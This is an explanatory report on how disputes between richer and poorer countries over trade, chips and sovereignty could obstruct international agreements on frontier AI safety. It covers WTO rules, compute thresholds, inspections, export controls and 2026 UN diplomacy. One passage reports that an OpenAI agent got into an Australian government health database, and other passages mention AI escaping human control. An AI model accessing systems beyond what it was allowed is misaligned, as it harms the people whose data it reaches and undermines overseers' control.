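# Trade conflict between richer and poorer countries as an obstacle to international AI safety agreements

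## The countries, the trade rules and the AI agreements under discussion

An international AI safety agreement is an agreement among states that aims to prevent severe harm from frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models of a given time. It might limit how powerful these models may become, or require governments to test them, inspect the sites where companies build them and report accidents. A few companies make frontier models, most of them in the United States and China. Almost every other state gets the technology from abroad.

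Many of those other states have argued with richer countries for decades about who gains from new technology. The disputes concern patents on medicines, customs duties on digital goods, control over data, and access to vaccines that companies develop from virus samples that poorer countries supply. An AI safety agreement would raise similar questions, because countries without frontier developers would have to accept rules about a technology that others own. The old disputes might block an agreement, or only increase the concessions needed to reach one.

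### Countries and negotiating groups

"Global South" means the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania. "Global North" means the industrialized high-income countries, chiefly those of North America and Europe, and Japan. Neither term has a legal definition, and countries negotiate in groups with other names.

The largest group of developing countries is the Group of 77 (G77), which 77 countries formed at a United Nations trade conference in 1964 and which now has more than 130 members. It bargains jointly on economic questions at the UN, usually as "the G77 and China", because China supports many of its positions but does not consider itself a member. The African Group coordinates African governments at the UN and, separately, at the World Trade Organization (WTO). The least developed countries are about forty states that the UN lists based on their income, health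 and education, and economic vulnerability. Some countries, such as Sierra Leone, belong to all three groups.

India, Brazil and China are hard to classify as richer or poorer countries. India is a G77 member with low average incomes, but it also has one of the world's largest software industries and hosted the global AI summit of February 2026. Brazil, a farm exporter, often wants freer agricultural trade than India does, and in 2019 it promised the United States that it would begin to forgo developing countries' special treatment in new WTO talks. China is the world's second-largest economy and an AI power. It still calls itself a developing country at the WTO, although it announced in September 2025 that it would seek no new special treatment there. In a negotiation over frontier AI, China would be among the states with frontier systems to restrict, but it would present itself as a partner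 of the states that want access to them.

### How the WTO decides

The WTO has 166 members and decides by consensus. Under its founding agreement, a decision passes if no member present at the meeting formally objects. The agreement also allows votes, with one per member, but governments almost never call them. A single country can therefore stop a decision that all the others want, though doing so alone invites pressure from larger trading partners. The consensus rule blocked ministers again in March 2026, when a 1998 pledge not to charge customs duties on electronic transmissions lapsed.

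WTO members that cannot persuade everyone can write a plurilateral agreement, which binds only those that join it, as the WTO's agreement on government purchasing does. But adding a new plurilateral agreement to the WTO's rulebook requires consensus, so countries that have no intention of joining can block it. In 2024 India and South Africa blocked an agreement on investment procedures that more than 120 members supported, most of them also developing countries.

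Developing members also receive longer deadlines, lighter duties and technical help, which the WTO calls special and differential treatment. Each member decides whether to claim developing status, while least-developed status follows the UN list. The WTO's Trade Facilitation Agreement, in force since 2017, takes this treatment furthest. A developing member sets its own dates for many of the agreement's customs reforms and can make some reforms conditional on outside help. An AI agreement modeled on it could bind the AI powers at once and give poorer members years to build their own testing capacity.

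Governments are more likely to negotiate AI safety at the UN or in a smaller group than at the WTO. Their existing trade commitments would still apply, including promises about software code and data that an inspection system might conflict with.

### What an agreement might contain

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviewed the proposals that researchers and campaigners had published since 2023 and found that most would regulate any model whose training uses more than a set amount of computation. That amount is measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each of which is a single step of arithmetic. Computation is an imperfect proxy for danger, but more of it tends to produce more capable models, and it depends on chips from a concentrated supply chain that governments can monitor.

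The proposed thresholds range from 10²¹ FLOP in one scheme to 10²⁵ in another. One Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, running at about 40 percent of its peak speed would reach the lower figure in a month, while reaching the higher figure in the same time would take ten thousand of them. A limit of 10²¹ would bring university groups and start-ups in Nairobi or São Paulo under international supervision. A limit of 10²⁵ would exempt nearly all of them, and their governments would mainly give up the option of building a frontier model later. They would also need laws to supervise domestic data centres, so that a company could not move a forbidden training run there.

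Some of the schemes that Scholefield and colleagues reviewed go further and reserve the most powerful models for a joint international laboratory, or ban models above a third threshold. Under a joint laboratory, a country outside the AI powers would give up the right to build such models, which it cannot yet do, in return for whatever access and votes the founding treaty gave it. The threshold would also have to change after countries had signed, since better algorithms let developers do more with the same computation. One proposal has the parties meet at least once a year to review it, while other researchers want revisions as often as every couple of months. The WTO's version of consensus would be poorly suited to such frequent changes. The parties could let a technical body set the threshold, but smaller states would then be accepting obligations whose content they might not control.

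Testing before release is a second possible function. Developers or outside evaluators would check a model for dangerous abilities, such as helping with cyberattacks or weapons, and the result would determine whether the company could continue developing the model or release it. The main duty falls on the developer and its home government. Other countries would have to decide whether to trust foreign test results and whether to keep untested models off their markets, which could mean losing access to cheap products. The tests are hard to judge from outside, and Britain's AI institute warned in 2024 that evaluations could not yet certify a system as safe, a point Scholefield and colleagues stress. Researchers also disagree about who should bear the burden of proof. If developers must show that a model is safe, instead of regulators showing that it is dangerous, a late entrant from a poorer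 country would face a high fixed cost before selling anything.

Inspections would check whether states and companies comply with an agreement. Scholefield and colleagues propose audits of models, information security and company governance, and would give a network of national AI safety institutes the power to pause development. Countries that are not AI powers would have to admit inspectors to large data centres on their territory and compel the operators to cooperate. How much this feels like a loss of sovereignty would depend partly on who the inspectors are. Governments launched an international network of such institutes in November 2024 with ten members. Kenya was the only member from Africa, and there were none from Latin America.

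Incident reporting probably requires the least of these countries. Governments would agree on what counts as a serious AI incident and pass reports to one another. At the UN Security Council in September 2026, the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio called for a common definition and a shared reporting mechanism, and OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman asked for fast systems to classify and report incidents, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). A participating state would need an office able to collect reports from its banks, hospitals and ministries, and it would sometimes have to admit to embarrassing breaches. In return, it would get warnings from other states. Even a country with no frontier developer, such as Australia, might want these. On the day of the Council meeting, the Australian prime minister revealed that one of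 OpenAI's agents had got into a government database of health statistics, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

The most contentious function is control over chips and model weights, the trained parameters that make up a finished model. A country outside the AI powers would have to police its own importers and data centres for a regime that others designed, and it might lose customers as well. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese entities rent computing power, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Restrictions on weights would reach further. Open-weight models, which anyone with enough hardware can download and run, give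 a country without a frontier developer its best chance of running advanced AI on its own machines. A safety rule against publishing the most dangerous weights would remove that chance for the most advanced models, whatever its motive.

Little of this literature deals with distribution. Scholefield and colleagues left global inequality out of their review, saying that the proposals they covered did not directly apply to it.

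### Where the talks stand in late 2026

The UN General Assembly created two AI bodies in August 2025. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, co-chaired by Bengio and one other expert, has 40 members drawn from across the UN membership. They serve in a personal capacity and report on the evidence without prescribing policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting of governments and other interested parties, open to all member states, with its first two sessions scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027. Neither body's mandate covers military AI, and neither can impose anything on a state or a company.

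UN Security Council resolutions can legally bind every UN member. On 23 September 2026 the Council held what the Center on International Cooperation describes as its first meeting devoted to safety risks from increasingly capable AI, including loss of human control. France convened it as a ministerial briefing, and executives from OpenAI and Anthropic spoke alongside Yoshua Bengio. Anthropic's Dario Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Most states would give up almost nothing by agreeing to this ban, because they already renounced such weapons under a 1972 treaty. But the United States and China can each veto Council resolutions, and *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (The News International, 2026) reported that the United States rejected international controls while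 China called for shared global governance.

Coalitions of willing states have moved faster. Two days before the Council met, Finland and Norway launched an appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). Its signatories want companies to accept independent evaluation and mandatory testing before deployment, and governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also call on UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds. The text contains two concessions to poorer countries, with no money attached to either: oversight should not widen the gap in access to AI's benefits, and all regions should have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.

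Leaders or foreign ministers from 20 countries signed the Call, along with the president of the European Commission. By the next day, 21 countries had signed, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Five of the original 20 belong to the G77 (Bahrain, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates), and three of those five are rich. The original list includes no Latin American or least developed countries, and India, China and the United States are also absent. So the Call has some support in the Global South, though much less than a count of its non-European signatures would suggest.

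France followed on 9 November with a declaration that companies signed too. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine states: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom. Kenya and South Africa, which had backed the Finnish-Norwegian Call, are not among them. The signatories promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models, and the developers among them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, commit to mechanisms for shutting down models within their control. Governments, researchers and developers commit to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems for incidents. They also see value in strengthening existing reporting arrangements and in exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. The signatories acknowledge the danger when users strip safeguards from open-weight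 models, and also the importance of preserving the benefits of open development.

The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the Paris discussions, but the United States did not sign the declaration, and neither did China, Google or Meta. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that the declaration sets no shared risk limits and that the French safety group CeSIA considers it too weak. Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20, the forum of major economies, in 2027, according to Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026). That would include India, Brazil and South Africa in the talks alongside the United States and China, but almost none of the poorest countries.

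The AI powers have meanwhile dealt directly with each other. After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China announced a channel for communicating about AI-related incidents and a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). Officials expected the dialogue to cover shared testing methods and a direct alert line for serious incidents, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026). When Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen in November, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent, as reported by AsiaOne. The two presidents plan to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Other countries are not part of the incident channel, although an AI accident serious enough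 to trigger it could easily affect them.

China has a separate offer for the Global South. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization headquartered in Shanghai. A year later, at the annual World AI Conference in the same city, Beijing was promoting a package of training and infrastructure for developing countries while seeking more influence over global rules (Chen, 2026, *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access*). The mood there differed from that in Paris. Nambaryn Enkhbayar, a former president of Mongolia, argued that regulation should not come at the very beginning and that countries first had to be able to take up the technology's opportunities.

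There is no binding global agreement on the safety of frontier AI. The Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI is a treaty, but it covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law. *Architecture Without an Architect* (Chesterman, 2026) calls the international response to AI fragmented, unevenly representative and "overwhelmingly non-binding". It cites a 2024 UN estimate that the seven wealthy members of the G7 were party to all seven of the most important AI governance initiatives, while a hundred states were party to none. Most poorer countries have therefore never had to decide whether to accept a binding rule on frontier AI, so evidence about how they would bargain has to come partly from treaties they have had to decide on, above all those on trade, medicines, nuclear technology, the ozone layer and the oceans. These treaties are imperfect guides because inspectors can measure physical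 goods such as uranium and refrigerant gases, whereas anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them.

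## Three views of how far the trade divide stands in the way

Governments, researchers and AI executives mostly agree that richer and poorer countries want different things from frontier AI, but they draw different conclusions from this. Several governments and campaign groups in the Global South fear that safety rules written by the leading AI powers would keep control of the technology with those who already have it. On this view, poorer countries should rewrite such rules or refuse them. Others consider the trade divide secondary, because a few states control the technology and an agreement depends mainly on them. Supporters of a bargain think the AI powers must meet developing countries' demands to get an agreement, and could do so without giving up too much.

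### Safety rules as gatekeeping

Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, made the gatekeeping argument at the UN Security Council's meeting on frontier AI in September 2026. He accepted much of the case for safety, saying that humans must stay in control of AI and be able to limit the speed and nature of its future capabilities (Geo News, *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion*, 2026). But he also warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping" (quoted in Jahangir and Hendrix, *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN*, 2026).

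Dar argued that an AI system that escapes human control, or helps someone build a biological weapon, could harm people in countries that had no part in making it. He concluded that a handful of companies or governments should not decide how to manage such dangers. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, similarly told the General Assembly that every state should have the chance to shape AI's rules because AI will affect every state.

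The argument also concerns when an agreement takes effect. If an agreement forbids anyone to train a model above a certain size, the rule is the same for every country, but companies that passed that size before it took effect keep their models, customers and income. A company in Lagos or Lahore that had hoped to catch up must stay below the limit. Dar told the Council that if a few actors set the pace while restrictions hold others back, existing divides will widen and a safety agenda could turn into a strategy of technological exclusion. This could happen even if the rule were sincerely meant for safety, because it would preserve the same lead.

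Poorer countries also have reason to doubt that the rule-makers share their priorities. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) describes how countries outside the West come to depend on AI systems and regulations that others designed for other conditions. According to the paper, the African Union's 2024 AI strategy groups the risks under four headings: environmental damage, system-level problems such as bias and weak data protection, structural problems such as unemployment and unequal access, and harm to African values. These do not include loss of human control over AI, the subject of the Council meeting. A treaty confined to catastrophic risks would leave out most of the concerns African governments have stated.

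Okolo and Raji also report that by July 2025 no country in their "Global Majority", a group that largely matches the Global South, had signed the Council of Europe's AI convention. This is weaker evidence of exclusion than it looks, because Argentina, Costa Rica, Mexico, Peru and Uruguay helped negotiate the convention and still had not signed it. Including these countries in negotiations may be necessary to win them over, but it was not enough here.

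Some holders of this view add that AI already burdens the South. Two networks of campaign groups, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, addressed a statement to the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026. In APC's *Joint statement issued by the Global Digital Justice Forum* (2026), they argue that the emerging AI order "lacks legitimacy". They write that communities in the South supply minerals, land, energy, water and the poorly paid labour that prepares training data, while US and Chinese corporations control over 90 percent of the world's AI data centre capacity.

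Governments make a milder version of this complaint, and some of them see their minerals as leverage. Judith Suminwa Tuluka, the prime minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo, linked AI infrastructure to critical minerals, including cobalt. South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, said Africa must have a stake in shaping AI rules and tied this to the continent's mineral wealth. The Congolese government suspended cobalt exports in 2025 to push up the price, so it is willing to use such power. But cobalt matters much more for batteries than for AI chips, so it probably gives little leverage over a safety agreement.

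Few of these governments conclude that poorer countries should stay out altogether. Nigeria came closest. "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia," its vice president, Kashim Shettima, told the General Assembly. In the speech, published by Premium Times as *Nigeria's Address At 81st United Nations General Assembly (Full Text)* (2026), he compared AI to a knife, which can kill in an assailant's hands and save a life in a surgeon's. The comparison fits deliberate misuse but not the danger that most worries safety researchers, a system that acts against its users' wishes. Later in the speech, Shettima made something close to the usual argument for an international agreement when he acknowledged that no country can fully protect itself from dangers that begin abroad and named cyberattacks among the threats that exploit gaps between national responses.

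India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, claimed that each nation has a right to develop its own models and deploy them according to its own goals. A limit on training would be harder to reconcile with this than with anything asked for by Pakistan's Dar, who wanted a say in how fast the frontier moves. India might not object to a high enough limit today, while its developers are well below the frontier, but it would if they caught up.

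Most of the others want to rewrite the rules. Dunya News' *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026) reports that Congo's foreign minister, Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, told the Security Council that developing countries could not be "mere users" of technology designed elsewhere, and should not simply receive standards they had not properly helped to create. Okolo and Raji want these countries involved from the start of a negotiation. They propose rotating leadership posts, regional working groups with real power to decide, and oversight committees with fair representation for poorer countries.

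The Forum and the Alliance call for "common but differentiated responsibilities", a principle that governments wrote into the UN climate convention in 1992. Under it, all countries share the duty to act, but those with the most means and the largest part in causing the problem should do more. Applied to frontier AI, it would put the heaviest duties on the states that host frontier developers, as most safety proposals would. But the principle could also lead a state to stay out of an agreement. The United States refused to join the 1997 Kyoto Protocol partly because it set no emission limits for China or India. An AI agreement could avoid that dispute by assigning duties according to a country's AI capability, regardless of income, since China would then carry the heaviest duties alongside the United States.

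The main weakness of the gatekeeping argument is that a rule can protect the leaders' position and still prevent a disaster. Refusing the rule would not make a poorer country safer, and such countries often have fewer specialists to repair a hacked hospital network or contain an outbreak. The UN and Barbados scheduled a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown for 23 November 2026 to narrow the gap between fast-growing risks and many countries' capacity to deal with them, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

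Governments also apply the argument unevenly. Dar praised China's planned World AI Cooperation Organization, of which Pakistan is a founding member, although China is an AI power and could become a gatekeeper too. The Forum and the Alliance apply it more consistently, criticizing both Chinese and American corporations.

### Disagreements within the Global South

The leaders who spoke in September did not take a common position. Türkiye's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, said that an international legal framework was long overdue and urged governments to move faster toward a UN convention on AI. (Türkiye belongs to NATO but claims developing status at the WTO.) The next day Argentina's president, Javier Milei, argued that government control over AI innovation would give some people the power to limit what everyone else can create. According to Jahangir and Hendrix, Milei promised not to regulate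 preemptively and offered tax incentives, along with limited liability for companies that operate with AI agents.

Milei distrusts regulators in general, including those of his own country, so his objection has little to do with the trade divide. Nigeria's speaker was also sceptical of a focus on danger, but because the country's government wants AI for health care, farming and economic growth, and fears losing the chance. An offer of computing power and training might change Nigeria's position but would probably do little to change Argentina's. A country that offers AI companies low taxes and limited liability while others restrict them might also attract some of the work that an agreement forbids elsewhere.

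Some poorer countries want faster action. The ambassador of Liberia, one of the least developed countries, warned that hesitating now could lead to catastrophe later, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). South Africa signed the Finnish-Norwegian call for mandatory testing of frontier models in the same week that Lamola demanded an African role in making the rules. Its government evidently saw no contradiction between supporting safety rules and wanting more control over them.

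These speeches are weak evidence of how governments would negotiate, because there was no draft treaty and no government had to say what it would accept or give up. If the G77 formed a joint position, it would probably focus on access, training and money, which Nigeria, Bangladesh and Congo all want, and remain vague about limits on frontier models. That would make it easier to win the group's support for an agreement by offering these things, but it would leave each member free to object when the details came up.

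### The case for a small group

People who consider the trade divide secondary often start from the supply chain. Most of the advanced chips that frontier developers need come from one manufacturer in Taiwan, TSMC, which depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML sells. If the governments with power over these companies agreed on limits, they could deny chips to anyone who broke them, without needing other governments' consent.

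A small group would also be quicker. Its members could share secret information about dangerous capabilities and revise a computing threshold without waiting for a worldwide consensus. Disputes over patents or farm subsidies would not stall the talks. Poorer countries could join later, once the rules worked, and would benefit from the lower risk whether or not they joined.

Supporters of a small group disagree about who should be in it. In a 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed a coalition of democracies. Its members would secure their chip supply, develop AI quickly and block or delay their adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. They would then offer AI's benefits to more and more countries in return for support. In 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that wants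 to stop the race to superhuman AI, proposed a treaty built around a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty would restrict the scale of AI training and require checks on where chips are and how they are used.

The choice matters because a coalition of democracies could regulate its own companies but would have only indirect power over China's. Export controls might slow Chinese developers, but would not make them test their models or report accidents. A US–China agreement would cover companies in both countries, if each country could verify what the other was doing. It would also look more like gatekeeping to other countries, since two rivals would be setting the rules for a technology they both sell.

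Either group would need more outside help than the supply-chain argument implies. Third countries have data centres where companies can rent chips and ports through which smugglers can move them. Enforcing the US chip restrictions of November 2026, which also cover rented chips, depends partly on customs officers and company registries in places like Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates. A small group also has less of an advantage if cheaper training and open-weight models spread dangerous capabilities beyond its members.

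A coalition of democracies would also face a competing offer from China. ABC News reported that at the Security Council, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against cliques in the technology sector that force other countries to take sides, and urged governments to promote open-source models. A poorer country left out of a Western-led coalition could turn to Chinese models. To prevent that, the coalition would have to offer something at least as good, so it would again face the question of benefits that keeping the group small was supposed to avoid.

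### Refusal by the AI powers

Other sceptics think the real obstacle is that the AI powers are unwilling to be bound. They can accept most of the gatekeeping argument and still consider it irrelevant. An agreement on frontier AI needs the states where companies build it, so no concession to Nigeria or Pakistan will produce one if the United States will not join on any terms.

American officials gave this view plenty of support in 2026. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the Security Council that worries about control of AI were no reason to pause its development or constrain it with a new global structure. He warned that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", the Center on International Cooperation reported. Three months earlier, at a Washington summit of Pax Silica, a US-led partnership on AI and chip supply chains, Under Secretary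 of State Jacob Helberg urged governments to approach AI through "the lens of opportunity" instead of restriction, according to IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026).

The agreements that the United States declined to sign in the autumn of 2026 also support this view. Neither the Finnish-Norwegian appeal nor the Paris declaration would have required it to pay for anything substantial, so the cost of satisfying the Global South can hardly have been its main reason for declining.

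China's willingness is harder to judge. Its diplomats speak in favour of shared global governance, but no one has yet asked Beijing to accept foreign inspectors in its data centres. China also promotes open-weight models as a way for other countries to choose their own technology. An agreement that restricted the most capable open models would weaken China's influence in the countries it is courting.

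Still, Kratsios was rejecting global institutions, but the same administration had just agreed with China to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. A serious accident or a new president could also change US policy within months. Developing countries have complained about technology for decades, so their complaints would probably remain when the US government was ready to negotiate.

The refusal is also partly a trade position. Kratsios said that the United States wanted its allies and partners to share in the benefits of AI. Helberg criticized "digital sovereignty", which he described as the belief that a country should build and control every layer of the technology within its own borders, and recommended partnerships among free-market economies instead. India doesn't go that far, but the right it claims to develop its own models is a step toward what Helberg criticized. A government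 that accepted the American offer would get access to American technology but might have to give up some of its plans for independence from it. Many developing countries have received similar offers in digital trade negotiations.

### The demands as a price

Supporters of a bargain think that both the gatekeeping complaint and the refusal could become matters for negotiation. They start from the participation condition, which is the requirement that joining an agreement leave a state at least as well off as staying out. A government will join willingly only if

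B + M + S ≥ C

where B is the value of the benefits that the AI powers offer, M is the value of things that only members receive (such as early warnings), S is the extra safety that the country's own membership creates for it, and C is the cost of complying.

Suppose a country would have to spend $20 million a year on a regulator and inspections, expects to lose $30 million a year in data centre investment, and values members-only warnings at $10 million a year. If the big developers will be restrained whether or not it joins, S is close to zero. The country gets the added safety either way, so that safety gives it no reason to sign. Other benefits would have to be worth at least $40 million a year to make up the difference. Even a government fully convinced of the danger might hold out for this amount.

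The AI powers will pay only if the country's participation is worth more to them than the benefits cost. It could be worth far more than $40 million if the country might host a forbidden training run or a chip-smuggling route, but a small island state with no large data centres might be worth little to them unless the agreement needed its vote. Such a bargain would therefore send money to the countries that could do the most to undermine the agreement, which are unlikely to be the poorest.

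The AI powers could also meet the condition by penalizing countries that stay out, for example by denying them chips. Cullen O'Keefe, an American lawyer who works on AI policy, combined both methods in his 2024 proposal, "Chips for Peace". The name recalls "Atoms for Peace", President Eisenhower's 1953 offer to share civilian nuclear technology. O'Keefe's coalition, probably led by the United States, would regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits with other members and use its control over advanced chips as leverage to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading to states outside. To a government in Islamabad, the threat to withhold chips might look like the exclusion that Dar described. Supporters would answer that any country could join and receive the benefits, but that is true only if poorer countries can meet the terms of entry.

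Several of the demands from September 2026 are for things money can buy. Bangladesh's prime minister, Tarique Rahman, asked for technology transfer, skills and affordable access to modern technology. Congo's prime minister backed a proposed fund to build countries' AI capacity. The Forum and the Alliance want investment in computing that the public can use worldwide. Countries other than the AI powers could supply some of this. South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, for example, proposed a Global AI Hub to ensure that no country misses out on AI's basic benefits.

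The climate passage in Nigeria's speech contains a model for such a deal. Nigeria remains committed to the Paris climate agreement and is working toward net-zero emissions by 2060, and it asks for technology transfer, training and accessible finance in return. Shettima insisted that this finance should follow from shared responsibility, not charity. So a government that rejects "paranoia" about AI already accepts costly restrictions in another field, at least on paper, when help comes with them.

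Other demands concern authority. Mottley wants every state to be able to help shape the rules, and Dar wants forums under the UN in which all countries participate. The AI powers could easily grant seats on a body that only gives advice. Seats on a body that sets training limits would be a much larger concession, because other countries could then restrict American or Chinese companies. Similarly, subsidized access to a model would be a smaller concession than a copy of its weights, because the owner would keep control of the model. A bargain that offered benefits without power might satisfy Bangladesh, but probably not India.

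The benefits that the AI powers could offer are also hard to make both safe and reliable. If a poorer country uses a model on the provider's servers, the provider can watch for misuse and cut off access, but the provider's government could also cut off access in a later dispute over tariffs. The provider could not take back a downloaded model, but it also could not stop anyone who removed the model's safeguards. Offering money instead avoids this problem, but parliaments can stop paying, and a state whose AI gave it an overwhelming advantage might see little reason to keep old promises.

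### The questions that divide these views

How much the trade divide obstructs an agreement depends largely on whether the agreement needs the Global South. If a few governments can enforce limits through the chip supply, poorer countries can do little damage by refusing to join, so they have little bargaining power. If developers can move their work to a country outside the agreement, every possible host gains bargaining power. The answer may differ between parts of an agreement. Two governments could agree to cap the size of their own companies' models, but they could not run a worldwide incident-reporting system by themselves.

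It is also uncertain whether existing trade rules and claims to sovereignty would hinder inspections. An inspector might need to see software code, training records or how a data centre uses its chips. Some countries want to keep data and computing under national control, which could make foreign inspectors unwelcome. But richer countries have promoted trade rules that stop governments from demanding access to a foreign company's source code. If those rules cover safety inspections, the obstacle would come from richer countries as well.

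People who favour a bargain have to show that payments persuade countries to join and comply. Past treaties offer some evidence, including the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons in return for peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament. But a country may sign for security reasons and take the money as an extra, or it may take the money and do little. Supporters of the gatekeeping view can point to cases in which richer countries promised technology and delivered it late or not at all.

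Even a record of successful payments would not show whether AI's benefits can be shared safely and credibly. Unlike AI, vaccines and refrigeration equipment do not become more dangerous as they improve, and their suppliers cannot switch them off from abroad. The AI powers would have to find benefits that recipients could rely on for decades and that would not spread the capabilities the agreement is meant to contain.

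## Whether an AI safety agreement needs the Global South

How much an AI safety agreement needs developing countries depends on its purpose and on how long dangerous AI remains expensive. Several of these countries host large data centres that foreign companies can rent, some are transit points for smuggled chips, and every country has residents who could misuse a cheap, dangerous model.

### Who has the chips

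Epoch AI, a research group, estimates from customs records that 72 percent of the world's new AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China (*Geopolitics of AI*). All other countries, rich and poor, received about 18 percent. The United States extended its lead in the first half of 2026, when it acquired 78 percent of new capacity, according to 何 (2026), in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. China has a larger share of the world's AI chips by number, but many of them are weaker models, partly because of export controls.

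Frontier training is even more concentrated. *Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard* adds up the estimated training computation of the models in Epoch AI's database and shows that the United States and China account for nearly all of it at the frontier. The database would miss a secret project, but one of this size would be hard to pay for. Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, which over a year would about equal Kenya's national budget. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that, if growth continues, the leading AI supercomputer of 2030 will cost $200 billion in hardware and draw nine gigawatts of power.

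Few companies make the hardware. AI chips depend on TSMC and ASML, and on high-bandwidth memory that comes mostly from Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints* estimates that four American chip designers used more than 90 percent of the world's supply of this memory in 2025, and a similar share of the advanced packaging that joins it to the processor. A new entrant would have to outbid them for both. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024) reports that each sensitive, export-controlled nuclear good has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in making AI chips have one to three.

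Belfield would use this concentration to enforce a treaty. Under the proposed Secure Chips Agreement, a country could import the most advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its regulation of frontier AI. The governments of the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan have the most power over the supply, and none of them belongs to the G77.

China is the main exception, since Huawei builds AI chips through a separate supply chain. Huawei's chips made up about 6 percent of the AI chips sold in 2025. Its data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has an estimated 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest data centre, which SpaceX runs in Tennessee. So China could not easily replace foreign chips yet, and Chinese companies have looked for ways to get them through other countries.

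### Computing in third countries

By the end of 2025, smugglers had brought chips equivalent to about 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China, according to Epoch AI's median estimate (the range is 290,000 to 1.6 million). That would be roughly a third of China's total computing power. Malaysia was probably one of the routes. In *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, Juniewicz found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia over a period in which Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The prices were typical of AI servers. Stewart (2026) cautions in *The Epoch Brief* that the gap does not prove smuggling, and countries' trade statistics often disagree for innocent reasons. Still, the smuggling estimates suggest that export controls fail to stop many chips when customs officers in third countries don't enforce them.

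A company can also rent chips over the internet instead of moving them. The US rule of November 2026 is meant to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions this way, according to the Commerce Department's export control office (BIS, 2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster explains the rule in a note to clients, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An exporter needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go into a data centre providing "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals around 760 H100s. Data centres that share work over a network count as one.

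A company with 760 H100s running at 40 percent of their peak speed would need about thirteen months to reach 10²⁵ FLOP, the level above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. The chip limit is therefore low enough to cover serious training runs. The rule also applies if a data centre takes on Chinese customers after buying the chips. Existing providers have 90 days to get a licence.

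The United States did not need Malaysia's consent to make this rule, which supports the case for a small group. But a Chinese company can rent through a subsidiary that conceals its owner, and the Malaysian authorities are better placed than American officials to find out who owns it. The rule had been in force for only two weeks by early December, so nobody yet knows how well it works.

It also shows how security rules can turn into a trade dispute. The United States now requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk that the chips will end up in China. Buyers with headquarters in the United States are exempt if the exporter reports the sale. An American cloud company can therefore equip a data centre near São Paulo without a licence, while a Brazilian competitor needs one. The US government can argue that it has more power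 to punish an American company that cheats, but a Brazilian trade official could reasonably call the exemption discrimination.

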